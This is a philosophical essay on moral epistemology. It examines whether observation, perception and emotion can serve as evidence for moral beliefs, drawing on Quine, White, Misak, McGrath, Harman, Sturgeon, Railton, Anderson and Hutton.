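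Quine considered whether "That's outrageous" could be an observation sentence. He supposed that everyone would agree to it on seeing somebody beat a disabled man or steal a wreath, without needing to know anything more. He argued that it would still not be an observation sentence, because people also apply it to many other acts, and their verdicts on those depend on background beliefs that other witnesses may not share. For example, two customers see a man take a handful of notes from a shop's till. One is outraged, but the other knows that the man owns the shop and is not. People standing in the same rain seldom disagree about whether it is raining. Quine's explanation was that sensations depend reliably on what everyone present can observe, while emotions also depend on what each person already believes.

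Quine admitted that sentences are observational to different degrees, so White asked why every speaker must agree, rather than most. Quine had already counted some sentences as observational for small groups of scientists. White gave the example of researchers who say "That's green" when their instruments register a certain wavelength. They rely on information that few other people have, as the physicist does when she sees an electron track. White added that observation sentences must depend on other beliefs to some extent, or nobody could correct them. For example, a host who knows that a rabbit is stuffed can correct a visitor who says "That's a rabbit".

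White conceded that reports of moral feeling often depend on the beliefs under test, while Quine's observation sentences usually do not. This dependence is more damaging than the general point that all observation involves some theory. If the mother feels innocent because she already doubts that a fetus is a human being, her feeling is not independent evidence against line 3. It would be as if the student saw blue whenever she doubted that the jar held acid. The mother's judgement is better evidence if it goes against what she believed, since her beliefs are then less likely to have produced it.

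### "That's cruel" and "That's bad"

Flanagan thought Quine had chosen a poor example. A beating and the theft of a wreath look nothing alike, and "outrageous" is so general that people apply it less consistently than narrower words such as "cruel". He suggested instead a sentence saying that it is cruel of that man to torture a disabled person, which he judged about as observational as "That's a rabbit".

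Jay Campbell objected that Flanagan's sentence is really two sentences, a report that the man is torturing someone and the judgment "That's cruel". The whole is an observation sentence only if both parts are, and "That's cruel" is not, because whether people accept it varies with what they know. A child who has never heard of dentists might think that a dentist was being cruel. We could add that Flanagan makes agreement too easy by using the word "torture", since anybody willing to call an act torture is already close to calling it cruel.

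Sinclair replies that Campbell sets a standard that "That's a rabbit" would fail too, as the stuffed rabbit shows. He says Quine fully accepted this in his later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more cautiously that Quine came close to appreciating the point but perhaps never quite did. Either way, the question is how observational a sentence is. Sinclair answers it by asking how far a child could get in learning to use the sentence simply by hearing it in the right situations. She would not get far with "That's outrageous", and perhaps not with "That's cruel". But he thinks she could learn much of how to use "That's bad" from her parents' reactions, and that this sentence is on a par with "It's raining".

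Feelings of obligation do not pass this test. In White's own account, moral principles lead a person from what she sees to what she feels, so reports of such feelings depend heavily on what she believes. Sinclair concludes that White was right that ethics has some contact with observation but wrong about where. Feelings can still support a moral belief by fitting with other evidence. Sinclair also thinks that the whole debate made too much of observation. Economics and history have few observation sentences to rely on, but they still help us understand things. And when witnesses disagree because one of them lacks some information, she can often get it, as the outraged customer can by asking who owns the shop.

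However, "That's bad" provides less of a check on moral beliefs than Sinclair suggests. A small girl hears it when she hits her brother, reaches for the stove, or puts her elbows on the table, so she may mainly learn what her parents disapprove of. Her parents also taught her to say "It's raining", but once she has learned it, she can put a hand out of the window and find that they are wrong. She can tell her father that he has done something bad if he breaks one of his own rules, but it is much less clear how she could discover that the rule itself was mistaken. Sinclair supports his view with Quine's remark that people share so many moral values because of careful instruction. But that instruction could equally explain why the members of a community would agree on the spot whether or not they were right.

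Still, the girl's three cases are not equally arbitrary. When she hits her brother he cries, and she can see and hear that without knowing what her parents think. Where the use of "bad" follows visible hurt, it has a basis that people from very different homes can observe together, which is missing in the case of the elbows. So some moral words are connected to observation. But while witnesses can accept "He's hurt" without any moral training, they need a further belief to get from there to "That's bad", even if hardly anyone would dispute that belief in this case.

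### Whether ethics and science do the same job

In a 1990 paper, Michele Moody-Adams rejected the comparison on which Quine's charge rests. As Oyedola and Oyedola summarise her argument, science tries to establish which statements are true in a way that commands agreement, while moral reflection gets people to examine their own attitudes and beliefs, mainly to guide conduct. Both are therefore connected with experience, but in different ways. According to Sinclair, Moody-Adams finds the empirical foothold of a moral theory in the critical self-understanding of the people it addresses. The head of the school would be an example. By considering how he would feel if somebody ranked the staff, he learned something about what he could honestly accept, without relying on agreement among witnesses.

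Oyedola and Oyedola side with Moody-Adams. They think Gibson exposed real flaws in Flanagan's argument, but that these flaws don't show that Quine was right. They argue that if two disciplines have different goals, it makes no sense to call one's method weaker than the other's. Alican replies that Moody-Adams describes an ideal way of doing ethics, not the way people actually do it. He thinks that in practice the difference between ethics and science is also a weakness.

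Alican has a point, because people who disagree about a moral question usually want more than to understand themselves. Suppose two sisters have to decide whether doctors should go on treating their dying father. They may both examine their own attitudes very carefully and still reach opposite conclusions, and each will want to know whether she is making a terrible mistake. Misak can't be satisfied with Moody-Adams's answer either, because if moral judgements are beliefs, they aim at getting something right. But what Moody-Adams describes is useful evidence for Misak. A woman who discovers that she can't live by a principle she has always professed has had a recalcitrant experience, even if it doesn't settle what her sister should think.

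### Misak's radical holism

Commentators disagree about whether Quine thought of moral judgements as beliefs. Campbell reads him as a non-cognitivist. Feleppa, in *Quine, Davidson, and the Naturalization of Metaethics*, finds him apparently committed to both cognitivism and its denial, and Alican thinks he was committed to neither. Misak's objection, which does not depend on who is right, is that Quine's own theory leaves him with no good reason to keep ethics out of the web of belief.

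Misak argues that Quine, having admitted a subject as far from the senses as mathematics, has no principled reason to exclude ethics. He could not exclude it on the ground that no single observation tests a moral principle, because no single observation tests arithmetic either. Nor could he exclude it because moral verdicts rely on other beliefs, since by his own account nearly all beliefs do. Her alternative, which she calls radical holism, rules out no area of belief in advance, so we have to look at how people inquire in each area to see whether experience makes a difference there.

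White had reached a similar position by the 1950s, when he wrote that knowledge and morals form a "seamless web". Pihlström points out that White's holism was more modest than Quine's in one respect. At his most extreme, Quine held that we test the whole of science against experience at once, whereas White thought that we test beliefs in limited groups. This makes moral cases easier to handle, because the mother has only five lines to reconsider rather than everything she believes.

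A defender of Quine can give a principled reason for treating mathematics and ethics differently. Mathematics helps scientists predict what they will observe. A chemist who works out how much soda will neutralise a jar of vinegar relies on arithmetic, and if she turns out to be right, her success partly confirms the arithmetic. Adding "cruelty is wrong" to her theory would not improve any of its predictions. Gilbert Harman built a well-known argument about explanation on a similar thought. Quine also warned against overstating his holism. In a passage that Gibson quoted against Flanagan, he said that observation sentences have empirical content individually. The web of belief therefore meets the senses at these sentences, and a subject belongs in the web because it helps to predict what we observe.

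Misak can object that this reply depends on the assumption that experience is sensory, which she rejects. Moral beliefs do help people anticipate their own judgements. Someone who thinks it is wrong to humiliate children can predict that she will also object to a public ranking of the staff. But this gives Misak little support, because a psychologist could make the same prediction from knowing the woman's upbringing, without supposing that her objection is correct.

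Quine's position has a problem too, because it gives an odd account of why people believe mathematics. Once the boy had proved that joining the midpoints of his four-sided figure makes a parallelogram, he was right to believe it, even if no engineer had used the result. Mathematicians also accept many theorems that no scientist has needed. If a proof is enough to justify a belief, then usefulness in prediction is not the only possible justification, and Quine can't reject ethics just because it lacks that usefulness.

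Misak has therefore shown that distance from the senses is a bad reason for excluding ethics, but not that moral beliefs belong in the web of belief on the same terms as mathematical ones. Mathematicians can nearly always agree on whether a proof is sound, and moral argument has no comparable way of producing agreement.

### Which differences are of degree and which of kind

Most of the differences that Quine relied on are differences of degree. Every report of experience depends on background beliefs, but "That's blue" depends on them less than "That's cruel" does, and "That's cruel" less than "That's an unjust tax". Some moral reports depend on them less than some scientific reports do. The woman who saw the teenagers tormenting a child by the canal needed far less special knowledge than the physicist who saw that an electron had gone through her cloud chamber. Reports also vary by degree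 in how many witnesses agree, how easily the witnesses can share what they know, and how often the reports prove wrong.

The student also has more independent checks than the mother. She can use her lemon juice and a fresh packet of litmus. The mother can wait until she is calmer, ask herself what she would think of a friend who had done the same, and talk to other women who have been through it. Any of these might change her mind, but her later reactions may come from the same convictions as her first.

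Those checks differ in kind. The student can put an electronic meter in the jar, which will register the acidity whatever anybody thinks. Nobody could build a meter for wrongness without first deciding which acts are wrong. When the mother checks her moral reaction, she may find that she had some fact wrong. But if the facts are not in doubt, she can compare her reaction only with other moral reactions and judgements, her own or someone else's. This part of Quine's charge holds even if "That's bad" is an observation sentence.

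Quine's claim that we can judge an act only by our moral standards does not follow. The mother judged her act by a standard she accepted, then found she could not believe the verdict. Her standard did not produce that reaction, and the reaction gave her a reason to reconsider the standard. She can test one part of her morality against another, but not against something wholly outside it.

Moral and scientific conflicts may also differ in kind in what they show. If two thermometers in the same glass of water read 20 and 25 degrees, at least one of them is wrong. Pihlström points to tragic cases in which someone feels obliged not to kill and also, because of her special situation, obliged to kill. He thinks White was too optimistic that people could always resolve such a conflict by rearranging their beliefs. Perhaps neither feeling is mistaken. "I ought to spare him" and "I ought to stop him"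 do not contradict each other as the two readings do, even when she cannot do both. Whichever she chooses, she may rightly regret not doing the other.

Whether this is a real difference of kind depends on the disputed principle that nobody can have an obligation to do the impossible. If the principle is true, she cannot be under both obligations at once, and one of her feelings is misleading, like one of the thermometers. If it is false, a person can have two conflicting moral experiences and have no reason to distrust either.

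## Seeing that an act is wrong

The woman who came upon the teenagers by the canal judged at once that they were being cruel. She saw the schoolbag over the water, the laughing faces and the child in tears. It is less clear whether she also saw the cruelty, or only classed what she saw as cruel. If people can perceive that an act is wrong, perception might support a moral belief in the way that looking at litmus paper supports a chemist's belief that a solution is acidic. Otherwise, her judgement may be evidence of little more than how her parents raised her.

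### What would count as a moral experience

Philosophers use the phrase "moral experience" for very different things. In *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, Sarah McGrath (2025) finds that they apply it to the feeling that a situation demands something of us, to emotions such as indignation, to moral judgements themselves, and to any experience that makes someone a better moral judge. She thinks they often conflate separate questions.

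McGrath argues that a person could believe that there are distinctively moral experiences but deny that ordinary experience can support moral beliefs, or the reverse. She draws a comparison with religion. Someone who infers a designer from the intricate structure of living things thinks that ordinary observation supports belief in God, but she need not think that anybody has ever had a religious experience. A mystic may think her argument worthless and hold that people can know God only by encountering him. Similarly, a school inspector might see from the attendance register that the weakest pupils stay away on days when marks are read out, and conclude that reading them out is wrong. He would be using experience to support a moral belief without having a distinctively moral experience.

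The word "experience" is also ambiguous. A babysitter with ten years' experience has had a lot of practice, which McGrath calls résumé experience because she can list it on her résumé. The taste of salt is an impression, a state that presents the world as being a certain way. Practice tends to make someone a better judge in general, while an impression directly supports a particular belief. A person can have one without the other, as experts in particle physics have years of practice but no impressions of particles. In ethics, the relevant practice might be what Aristotle recommended, which was to act well until one enjoys it and gets better at telling what a situation calls for. The woman at the canal may never have dealt with bullies before, but if she perceived the cruelty, she had an impression.

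### Why a single event matters

McGrath is interested in impressions because of what she calls singular moral knowledge, which is knowledge about a particular event or person, reached without inference. Someone who watches an event judges that particular event. Philosophers say they test moral principles against cases, but these are usually types of case. A reader who decides that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs has judged every act of that description, and so has accepted another, narrower principle.

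Suppose a teacher has always believed that reading out pupils' marks never wrongs a child. One morning she sits in on a reading, sees a boy hear his name last and try to smile at the others, and judges that this is cruel. This one case is enough to refute her belief, just as one black swan refutes the belief that all swans are white. It would not be enough if she had believed only that the practice does more good than harm. As with any counterexample, she could also keep her belief by giving up something else. She could decide that the practice is fine and that the head read this name out with too much relish.

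Perhaps she could have learned the same thing from a description, if somebody had thought to mention the smile. But people leave details out when they imagine a case, and they can't tell what they have left out. A real event includes details without anybody having to choose them.

McGrath discusses a well-known example of Fred, a utilitarian who believes that slavery could be justified if it produced more happiness than the alternatives. Fred watches *Roots*, a television series about slavery in America, and changes his mind. It is not obvious that he should, because a single event, however vivid, can overturn a general belief only if the belief covers it. Fred's principle concerned slavery that makes people happier on the whole, and the slavery he watched made them wretched. He has good reason to think that slavery will never meet his condition, but this is compatible with his principle.

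### Three accounts of what the witness sees

McGrath's main example is a frustrated parent who strikes a child in a parking lot, which an onlooker sees as an act of cruelty. Robert Audi and Preston Werner take the word "see" literally here. On Audi's view, the onlooker perceives the wrongness by perceiving the features that make the act wrong, much as people perceive that a man is angry by seeing his face and hearing his voice. We don't see anger the way we see red, but it would be odd to say that we only ever infer it.

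Werner argues from a contrast between two people who watch the same cruel act, one of whom is incapable of empathy. The same sights and sounds reach both, but their experiences are very different. Werner thinks the best explanation is that the badness of the act shows up in only one of the two experiences. But the contrast doesn't establish where the difference lies, because it could be that both people see exactly the same things and only one is horrified.

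The philosopher James Hutton's argument against literal perception is also inconclusive. He adds to Fred's story a woman, Wilma, who reads the book *Roots* and changes her mind just as Fred did. She has seen nothing, so Hutton concludes that moral experiences are not perceptual. McGrath replies that a woman who reads *The Scarlet Letter* learns that its heroine wears a scarlet letter. Her belief is about a colour although she has seen no colour, but it does not follow that experiences of colour are not visual. People can reach beliefs about the same subject by different routes, so Wilma's case does not show whether Fred perceived something.

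According to a second account, which Pekka Väyrynen and others favour, the onlooker sees only ordinary features, such as the raised hand, the difference in size and the flinch. She then infers that the act is wrong, through a habit that training has made so quick that she doesn't notice it. A doctor who glances at a rash and thinks "measles" has a similar habit. The main argument for this account is its economy. We already need such habits to explain expert judgement in other fields, and they seem to explain moral verdicts too, without a special perception of wrongness.

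On the inferential account, a person seems to learn less from a single event. If the teacher at the reading drew her verdict from a principle she already held, she merely applied what she believed. She might still have believed for years that humiliating a child is cruel without noticing that this covered the marks. The event would then show her that two of her beliefs conflict. But it could not take her beyond the moral outlook she already had, as the mother's reaction to her abortion may have done in White's example.

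McGrath's own proposal falls between the other two. She asks whether there is a way of experiencing moral qualities that suits them as taste suits saltiness. A person can know a pretzel is salty by looking at the grains on it, but she is missing something if she has never tasted salt. McGrath borrows Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has learned everything books can teach about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Her moral counterpart to Mary is Maria von Herbert, who studied Kant's ethics closely and wrote to him of a "vast emptiness" in which nothing attracted her. McGrath stipulates that Maria understands what morality requires and why, but Maria lacks any sense that it matters.

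On this view, feeling helps ordinary perception by drawing the onlooker's attention to whatever is amiss and by helping her move from how the act looks to the judgement that it was cruel. The cruelty need not be part of her visual experience, because the moral content may first appear in the judgement. McGrath nevertheless denies that this step is an inference, since a visual experience is not a belief and so can't be a premise. The step may be unconscious, and if the process is reliable, the onlooker knows that the act was cruel. The resulting judgement closely resembles Peirce's perceptual judgement, which is also unchosen and already shaped by training.

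For empirical support, McGrath cites a 2024 study by Kyong-sun Jin and colleagues that tested whether infants expect strangers to repay good and bad treatment in kind. She reports that children as young as fifteen months look longer when something is normatively "off". But infants also look longer at a toy that seems to pass through a wall. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the children were surprised by how people behaved than that they saw the behavior as wrong.

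An advantage of the proposal is that it does not require feeling. A magistrate who has heard hundreds of assault cases may recognise cruelty without feeling anything, just as someone can learn from a text message that a friend is wearing a blue shirt without seeing it. McGrath answers the objection that feelings are an unreliable guide to right and wrong by saying that colour experience would still be colour experience if it systematically misled us. This is a fair defence of the claim that moral experience exists, but it does not show whether we should trust that experience, and McGrath herself says that the onlooker has knowledge only if the process is reliable.

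The process is reliable if it tends to produce the verdict "cruel" when acts really are cruel. Each of the three accounts describes how the verdict arises in the onlooker, but none shows that the act's wrongness plays any part in producing it. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that the wrongness plays no part.

### Harman's burning cat

Harman accepted that people can see that an act is wrong. He held that all observation depends on theory, so someone with a moral outlook may perceive wrongness, just as someone trained in physics may perceive that a proton went by. He compared a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton," with someone who turns a corner, sees children setting a cat on fire, and thinks, "That's wrong." Neither of them reasons it out. Nicholas Sturgeon (2006), in *Moral Explanations Defended*, sets out the argument Harman drew from this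 comparison, roughly in these steps.

1. An observation is evidence for a claim only if the truth of the claim helps to explain why someone made the observation.
2. To explain why the physicist thought there was a proton, we need to suppose that there was one.
3. To explain why the onlooker thought the act was wrong, we need to suppose that the children set fire to the cat and that she has a certain moral outlook. We do not need to suppose that the act was wrong.
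4. So the physicist's observation is evidence of a proton, but the onlooker's is not evidence that the act was wrong.

The first premise is the idea that explains why a thermometer is good evidence about the weather. The second is that the physicist's training only partly explains the observation, because something in the chamber made the trail.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Its appeal is clearer if we add a second onlooker, who grew up believing that the pain of animals does not matter. He sees the same flames and hears the same howling, but he does not think the act is wrong. The two onlookers disagree because they have different outlooks. Adding that the act really was wrong would not help to explain what either of them thought.

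McGrath reads Harman as allowing that moral observations can confirm moral theories, although they have no connection with the kind of observation that matters in science. Harman did say that observation can confirm a moral theory "in this sense", meaning the weak sense in which any unreflective opinion counts as an observation. But he went on to argue that such opinions are not evidence of what they seem to reveal, so Sturgeon's reading fits the whole argument better. Quine had a different complaint, that ethics lacked observations on which all witnesses would agree. Harman's argument would apply even if everybody who saw the burning cat reacted the same way.

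Sturgeon thinks that Harman's claim about onlookers commits him to a much broader one. Suppose that Hitler's depravity helps to explain why he gave certain orders, and that someone who learns of the orders concludes that he was depraved. The depravity then helps to explain the belief, because it led to the orders and the orders led to the belief. To avoid this conclusion, Harman must deny that moral facts explain anything that anyone does. Yet people constantly explain conduct by moral character, and revolutions by injustice.

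Harman was not a moral sceptic. He thought that moral facts might be identical with natural facts of some kind, and natural facts can explain what people think. His argument is a challenge to show how moral facts help to explain what people think.

### Would she have judged differently?

Sturgeon's first published reply proposed a test. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have been the same even if the assumption had been false. So the question is whether the onlooker would still have thought the children's act wrong if it had not been wrong. A lecture handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) distinguishes two readings of this question.

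On the more natural reading, we imagine what the children would have been doing if they had not been acting wrongly. They would not have been torturing an animal for fun. Perhaps they would have been brushing the cat, and the onlooker would not have judged that they were doing wrong. Her judgement therefore depends on whether the act was wrong. Similarly, if slavery in the United States had been less evil, it would have involved less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly.

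On the other reading, we keep the flames, the howling and the children's laughter exactly as they were and suppose only that none of this was wrong. The onlooker would still have thought it was, so the wrongness now looks irrelevant to the onlooker's belief. Sturgeon answers that a physical fact fails the same test. If we keep the vapour trail but suppose that the physicist's theory is badly mistaken and such trails have nothing to do with protons, she will still think, "There goes a proton." If we may rely on our physics when we judge the physicist, we may also rely on our moral outlook when we judge the onlooker. If we may rely on neither, both observations fail, so ethics has no special problem in either case.

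People can fail the test even when their verdict is correct. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout gives the example of someone who hates children and thinks that any child having fun must be doing something wrong. He would have condemned these children whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of burning the cat plays no part in explaining his verdict.

Sturgeon shows that Harman was not entitled to assume physics in one case while setting aside moral beliefs in the other. But Sturgeon's test depends heavily on our background theory. An astrologer can say that a man would have been less bold if Mars had been elsewhere when he was born, and by her own theory she is right. To do better than the astrologer, we need some reason to trust the theory. The physicist has a reason because her theory makes correct predictions. She can put a magnet beside the chamber and see whether the track bends as a proton's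 should. No comparable test would show someone who doubted it that pointless cruelty is wrong. Sturgeon replies that explanations by moral character look plausible to nearly everyone who is not already a sceptic. That is true, and it answers Harman's claim to have found an independent reason for doubt, but it gives people who already doubt no reason to stop.

Another worry is that moral explanations are unnecessary. Whenever someone says that Hitler acted as he did because he was depraved, someone else can cite his hatred, paranoia and ambition instead. Sturgeon holds that the two explanations are compatible, so we can believe both, and that which is better depends on what we want to know. For example, a historian who says that poverty and injustice caused a revolt is telling us that the revolt did not depend on one particular landlord or one bad harvest.

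Neil Sinclair (not the Sinclair who studied White's dispute with Quine) argues that expressivists, who think that moral remarks express attitudes rather than state facts, can accept moral explanations. He treats these as "programme explanations", an idea he takes from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. Suppose that a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. Particular molecules break the glass, but the boiling ensures that some molecules or other will be moving fast enough to do it. Similarly, a society's injustice might ensure that there is some grievance of the kind that leads people to revolt. If Sinclair is right, such explanations cannot settle whether expressivism is true, so they won't help Misak to show that moral judgements are beliefs. Sturgeon, however, doubts that strategies like Sinclair's succeed.

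### Discontent in a society that everyone thinks just

In most of his examples, Sturgeon starts from a moral judgement and asks what lies behind it. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), describes how injustice could have noticeable effects before anyone has judged that it exists. He starts with a roof that collapses under snow. A builder says that the rafters ought to have been two inches by eight instead of two by six. This explains the collapse, even though it contains the word "ought", because it states what a roof needs to hold that much snow.

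Railton thinks a moral "ought" can explain things in the same way. He takes the right arrangement to be the one people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. A society that heavily discounts one group's interests is like the roof with thin rafters. It has a potential for dissatisfaction and unrest, whether or not anybody thinks it unjust.

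Suppose, for example, that every pupil in the school, including those at the bottom of the list, believes that reading out the marks is fair. The weakest pupils may still lose heart, feel ill on the morning of the reading, and stop listening to their teachers. These reactions don't come from a belief that the practice is unfair. Some of the pupils may later come to believe that it is, and part of the explanation will be how the school had treated them all along. Harman would explain their new belief by their moral outlook, but on Railton's account their outlook changed because their interests had counted for too little.

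McGrath concludes from this that social unrest can be evidence of injustice. If so, ordinary observation can support a moral belief without anyone seeing that anything is wrong. But a lack of unrest is quite weak evidence of justice, because a quiet society may still be deeply unjust, as Railton's own qualifications show. People whose interests count for too little may have learned to want little, live too far apart to organise, or face overwhelming force. Children and future generations cannot organise at all. Railton points out that plantation slavery in the New World appeared late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Unrest also does not always come from these people, since slave owners have taken up arms to keep their slaves.

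A more serious difficulty is that the unrest may show that a society is discounting some group's interests, but it can't show that discounting them is unjust. We must accept that as well to conclude that the society is unjust. Someone who thinks that God has assigned each caste its place can agree with Railton about the causes of a revolt and still condemn the rebels for pride. Railton acknowledges that his argument both presupposes and defends a particular moral theory. As with Sturgeon's test, the evidence bears on moral questions only for people who already hold some moral beliefs.

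### Doing without causal contact

Misak grants that ethics has no causal theory like the one for sight, so she does not claim that moral facts act on us. She therefore seems to concede Harman's third premise. If the wrongness of burning the cat did not help produce the onlooker's judgement, then the onlooker's outlook and what she saw are enough to explain that judgement.

Misak can still reject the first premise, that an observation is evidence only for what helps to explain it. She holds that a compelled judgement is good evidence if it stands up to scrutiny. Misak (2026) argues that it is a mistake to posit a separate kind of truth for each subject, because there is one concept of truth, which people work out differently in different subjects. So the physicist and the onlooker would both be aiming at truth in the same sense. In physics, a belief stands up to scrutiny partly because there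 is an account of how instruments detect particles, but it would not follow that beliefs in every other subject need the same support.

Mathematics gives Misak an example of evidence without causal contact, but not of evidence without any explanatory link. The boy who joined the midpoints of his four-sided figures learned something although no theorem acted on his senses. Yet the theorem explains what he found. He got a parallelogram every time because the midpoints of any such figure form one, and if that had been false, some of his more lopsided drawings would have come out differently.

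Perhaps moral argument sometimes has a link of this kind. The head of the school looked for a difference that would make it fair to rank the pupils publicly but unfair to rank the staff, and he found none. One explanation is that no such difference existed. Sturgeon notes that we explain other beliefs about reasons in this way, for example when we say that people came to think there was good reason to believe something because there was. Someone who dismissed all such explanations could not say that people accept Harman's argument because it is a good one. But Harman could reply that the head's outlook determined which differences he would count as relevant, since a head who thought that adults deserve more respect than children would have found a relevant difference at once.

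Misak's deeper reply comes from her account of truth. Harman treats the wrongness of the act and the onlooker's judgement as separate, and asks what connects them. For Misak, a true moral belief is one that would survive all experience and argument, including the onlooker's horror. It would therefore be no coincidence if inquiry, taken far enough, led people to the truth.

The difficulty with this reply is that if people's reactions help to determine which moral beliefs would survive, moral facts can't also explain those reactions in the way that the proton explains the vapour trail. The reactions also depend on what people are like, as Misak accepts. If human beings had never been troubled by the pain of animals, inquiry among them might have ended in the belief that it is fine to burn cats. Misak must then say either that burning cats would have been fine, which is hard to accept, or that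 some argument would have persuaded even people like that, which she has not shown.

Misak's position therefore concedes part of Harman's point. She can't treat one person's reaction to the burning cat as evidence of wrongness in the way that the physicist's observation is evidence of a proton, but she can still hold that it is some evidence. Sturgeon, who rejects Harman's argument, agrees that scepticism would not automatically follow even if every moral explanation failed, because moral beliefs might be justified in some other way. He adds that moral knowledge would then be quite unlike knowledge in other fields, on the most plausible account of the latter. This difference matters especially to Misak because she compares ethics with science.

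She may also have conceded more than she needed to. She can accept Sturgeon's explanations without supposing that wrongness has any power of its own, because all the causes in them are ordinary. If the child at the canal had been laughing too, and had thrown his friends the bag himself, the woman would not have judged that they were being cruel. The shopkeeper would have suspected the same customers whatever they did. We can discover this difference without first agreeing on a moral theory, and it is a reason to take the first woman's judgement more seriously. It shows that she was responding to the child's distress, though it does not prove that a child's distress is what makes an act cruel.

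## Feelings as evidence

When the woman by the canal judged that the teenagers were being cruel, she was probably also horrified. McGrath treats feeling as an aid to perception that an experienced magistrate can do without. Other philosophers think the horror itself can justify the woman's belief. People often rely on their feelings, but they also warn one another not to judge in anger. Both seem sensible, so it would be useful to know when an emotional response to an act or situation supports a moral belief.

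### What resentment could be evidence of

People don't choose to feel resentment or guilt, so these reactions fit the broad notion of experience that Misak takes from Peirce. Her 2008 article opens with the resentment that the philosopher David Velleman felt at a dinner companion's talk about smoking. If such experience is evidence, resentment can be defeasible evidence that a remark deserves resentment.

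Elizabeth Anderson points out that judging something valuable means judging that it is properly valued. Similarly, calling a remark offensive means saying that resentment is a proper response to it. Velleman's resentment shows something about him, but to be evidence that the remark he resents is offensive, it must also support the claim that resentment is proper.

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object is the way the emotion presents it. In *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, Hutton (2025) says that admiration is fitting if its object is excellent, and indignation if the act was wrong. Guilt is fitting only if the act was wrong and the person who feels guilty is to blame. A careful driver who hits a child who ran out from behind a van may feel terrible guilt, but his guilt is not fitting, even if we would think less of him for feeling nothing.

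Whether an emotion is fitting does not depend on whether it does any good. A clerk's resentment of a bullying manager may be fitting even if it leads to her losing her job. So the fact that she would be better off without the resentment is no reason to discount it as evidence.

### Learning from a career in politics

Anderson (2004), in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, argues that emotional experience can be evidence for or against value judgements. She is responding to people who want to keep values out of science because they think that evidence cannot support or undermine values and that scientists who rely on values will be dogmatic. To show that it can, she sets three conditions that any mental state must meet to be evidence for something.

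1. It must present the world as being a certain way.
2. It must be independent of the judgement it is evidence for.
3. It must answer to the facts, so that somebody could show it to be mistaken.

Anderson imagines Diane, who goes into politics looking forward to its challenges and the power it will bring. The backbiting wears her down, raising money makes her feel compromised, and her victories in the legislature feel hollow. These feelings make political life seem petty and corrupting to her. They are also independent of her earlier judgement. If they only reflected what she already thought and wanted, they would hardly come as an unwelcome surprise.

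Anderson introduces Diane's ally, Sharon, to show that whether the feelings are warranted depends on the facts. Sharon tells Diane that a law that seems merely symbolic has changed the terms of the whole debate. If this is true, Diane ought to feel triumphant, and events over the next few years may show whether it is. Sharon's attempt to persuade Diane makes sense only if feelings can be wrong about their objects.

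Anderson thinks that once a feeling has passed such tests, it would be crazy to ignore it, except in special cases such as depression. To ignore her feelings, Diane would have to keep believing that politics was worthwhile for her while gritting her teeth every day, which would be dogmatic. Anderson adds that millions of committed Communists in Eastern Europe gave up their deepest values when they found out what living under Communism was like.

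She also shows how researchers can use such evidence. Earlier studies had found that divorce leaves women financially worse off. The psychologist Abigail Stewart and her colleagues asked divorced women how they felt about their lives. Many acknowledged that they had less money but were pleased with the change, because they now controlled what they had. Seventy per cent of the women thought their personalities had improved since the divorce. Income figures alone would not have shown this. However, someone who has just divorced also has a motive to think well of the divorce.

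In most of these examples, people are finding out what is good for themselves. If Diane is miserable in politics, her misery is both a sign that it is a bad career for her and part of what makes it one. But indignation at an act does not help make the act wrong. The step from "this makes me miserable" to "this is bad for me" is therefore much shorter than the step from "this makes me indignant" to "this is wrong."

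Surprise also shows less than Anderson's example suggests. Suppose a man grew up in a homophobic town and later came to believe that gay relationships are not wrong. He sees two men kissing and, to his dismay, feels indignant. His indignation presents the kiss as wrong, goes against what he believes, and surprises him, just as Diane's feelings surprised her. But it gives him hardly any reason to return to his old opinion, because the feeling, though independent of his present beliefs, depends on what he was taught growing up. So he has to ask what produced a surprising feeling before he treats it as evidence.

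### Whether emotions justify beliefs as perceptions do

In *Moral Experience* (2022), Hutton gives emotions a larger role than Anderson does. He argues that if anyone has moral experiences, they consist of emotions, and that such experiences can be a basis for moral beliefs that a person does not infer from anything else. He argues for this by varying a few examples, including that of Fred, the utilitarian who changed his mind about slavery after watching *Roots*. Hutton imagines Barney, who shares Fred's principles and understands the characters but cannot feel with them. Hutton sees no reason to expect Barney to change his mind, because people with this deficit usually make moral judgements by applying rules they have learned.

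Another example is Pius, who believes it is wrong for unmarried couples to live together. He makes friends with the couple next door and comes to admire them greatly. When he learns that they are not married, he finds he cannot think badly of their relationship. Hutton compares him with Benedict, who has the same principles and similar neighbours but never warms to them. Hutton thinks Benedict would simply conclude that they were living in sin. But Pius would still have changed his mind if the friendship had grown entirely through letters, as Wilma did after only reading *Roots*.

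In each case the moral experience seems to come and go with the emotion, whether or not the person sees anything. Hutton concludes that the emotion is the moral experience. A defender of moral perception could reply that the emotion first causes a perception of wrongness, which then causes the belief. Hutton finds this needlessly complicated, since an emotion already presents its object as good or bad. In response to cases like McGrath's unmoved magistrate, he suggests that someone who recognises rudeness without feeling anything may be comparing it, perhaps unconsciously, with earlier cases that did make them angry.

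Hutton's argument depends on his predictions about what imaginary people would do, and some of these are less certain than others. Benedict might notice how kind his neighbours are to each other and begin to doubt his principle without ever growing fond of them. It is also unclear whether Pius's feeling supports his new belief. He admires the couple, but the belief he gave up was about unmarried people living together, and admirable people sometimes do wrong. Perhaps the friendship mattered because it showed him what their relationship was like.

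Even if Hutton is right that emotions cause such changes of mind, they may not justify the new beliefs, since propaganda also changes minds by arousing emotion. Christine Tappolet, in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), argues that emotions are a kind of perception and justify beliefs in much the same way as other perceptions do. On her view, just as someone who sees a bus coming is justified in believing that it is coming unless she has reason to distrust her eyes, someone who feels indignant at an act is justified in believing that it was wrong unless she has reason to distrust her indignation.

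Neil Sinhababu compares moral feeling with the experience of colour. On his account, guilt about lying to a friend causes the belief that the lie was wrong, much as the look of a leaf causes the belief that it is green. *Feeling Good* (Koh 2019) defends this account. The comparison explains how someone without moral feelings can still have moral beliefs. They can learn from other people that lying is wrong, as a blind person can learn that leaves are green.

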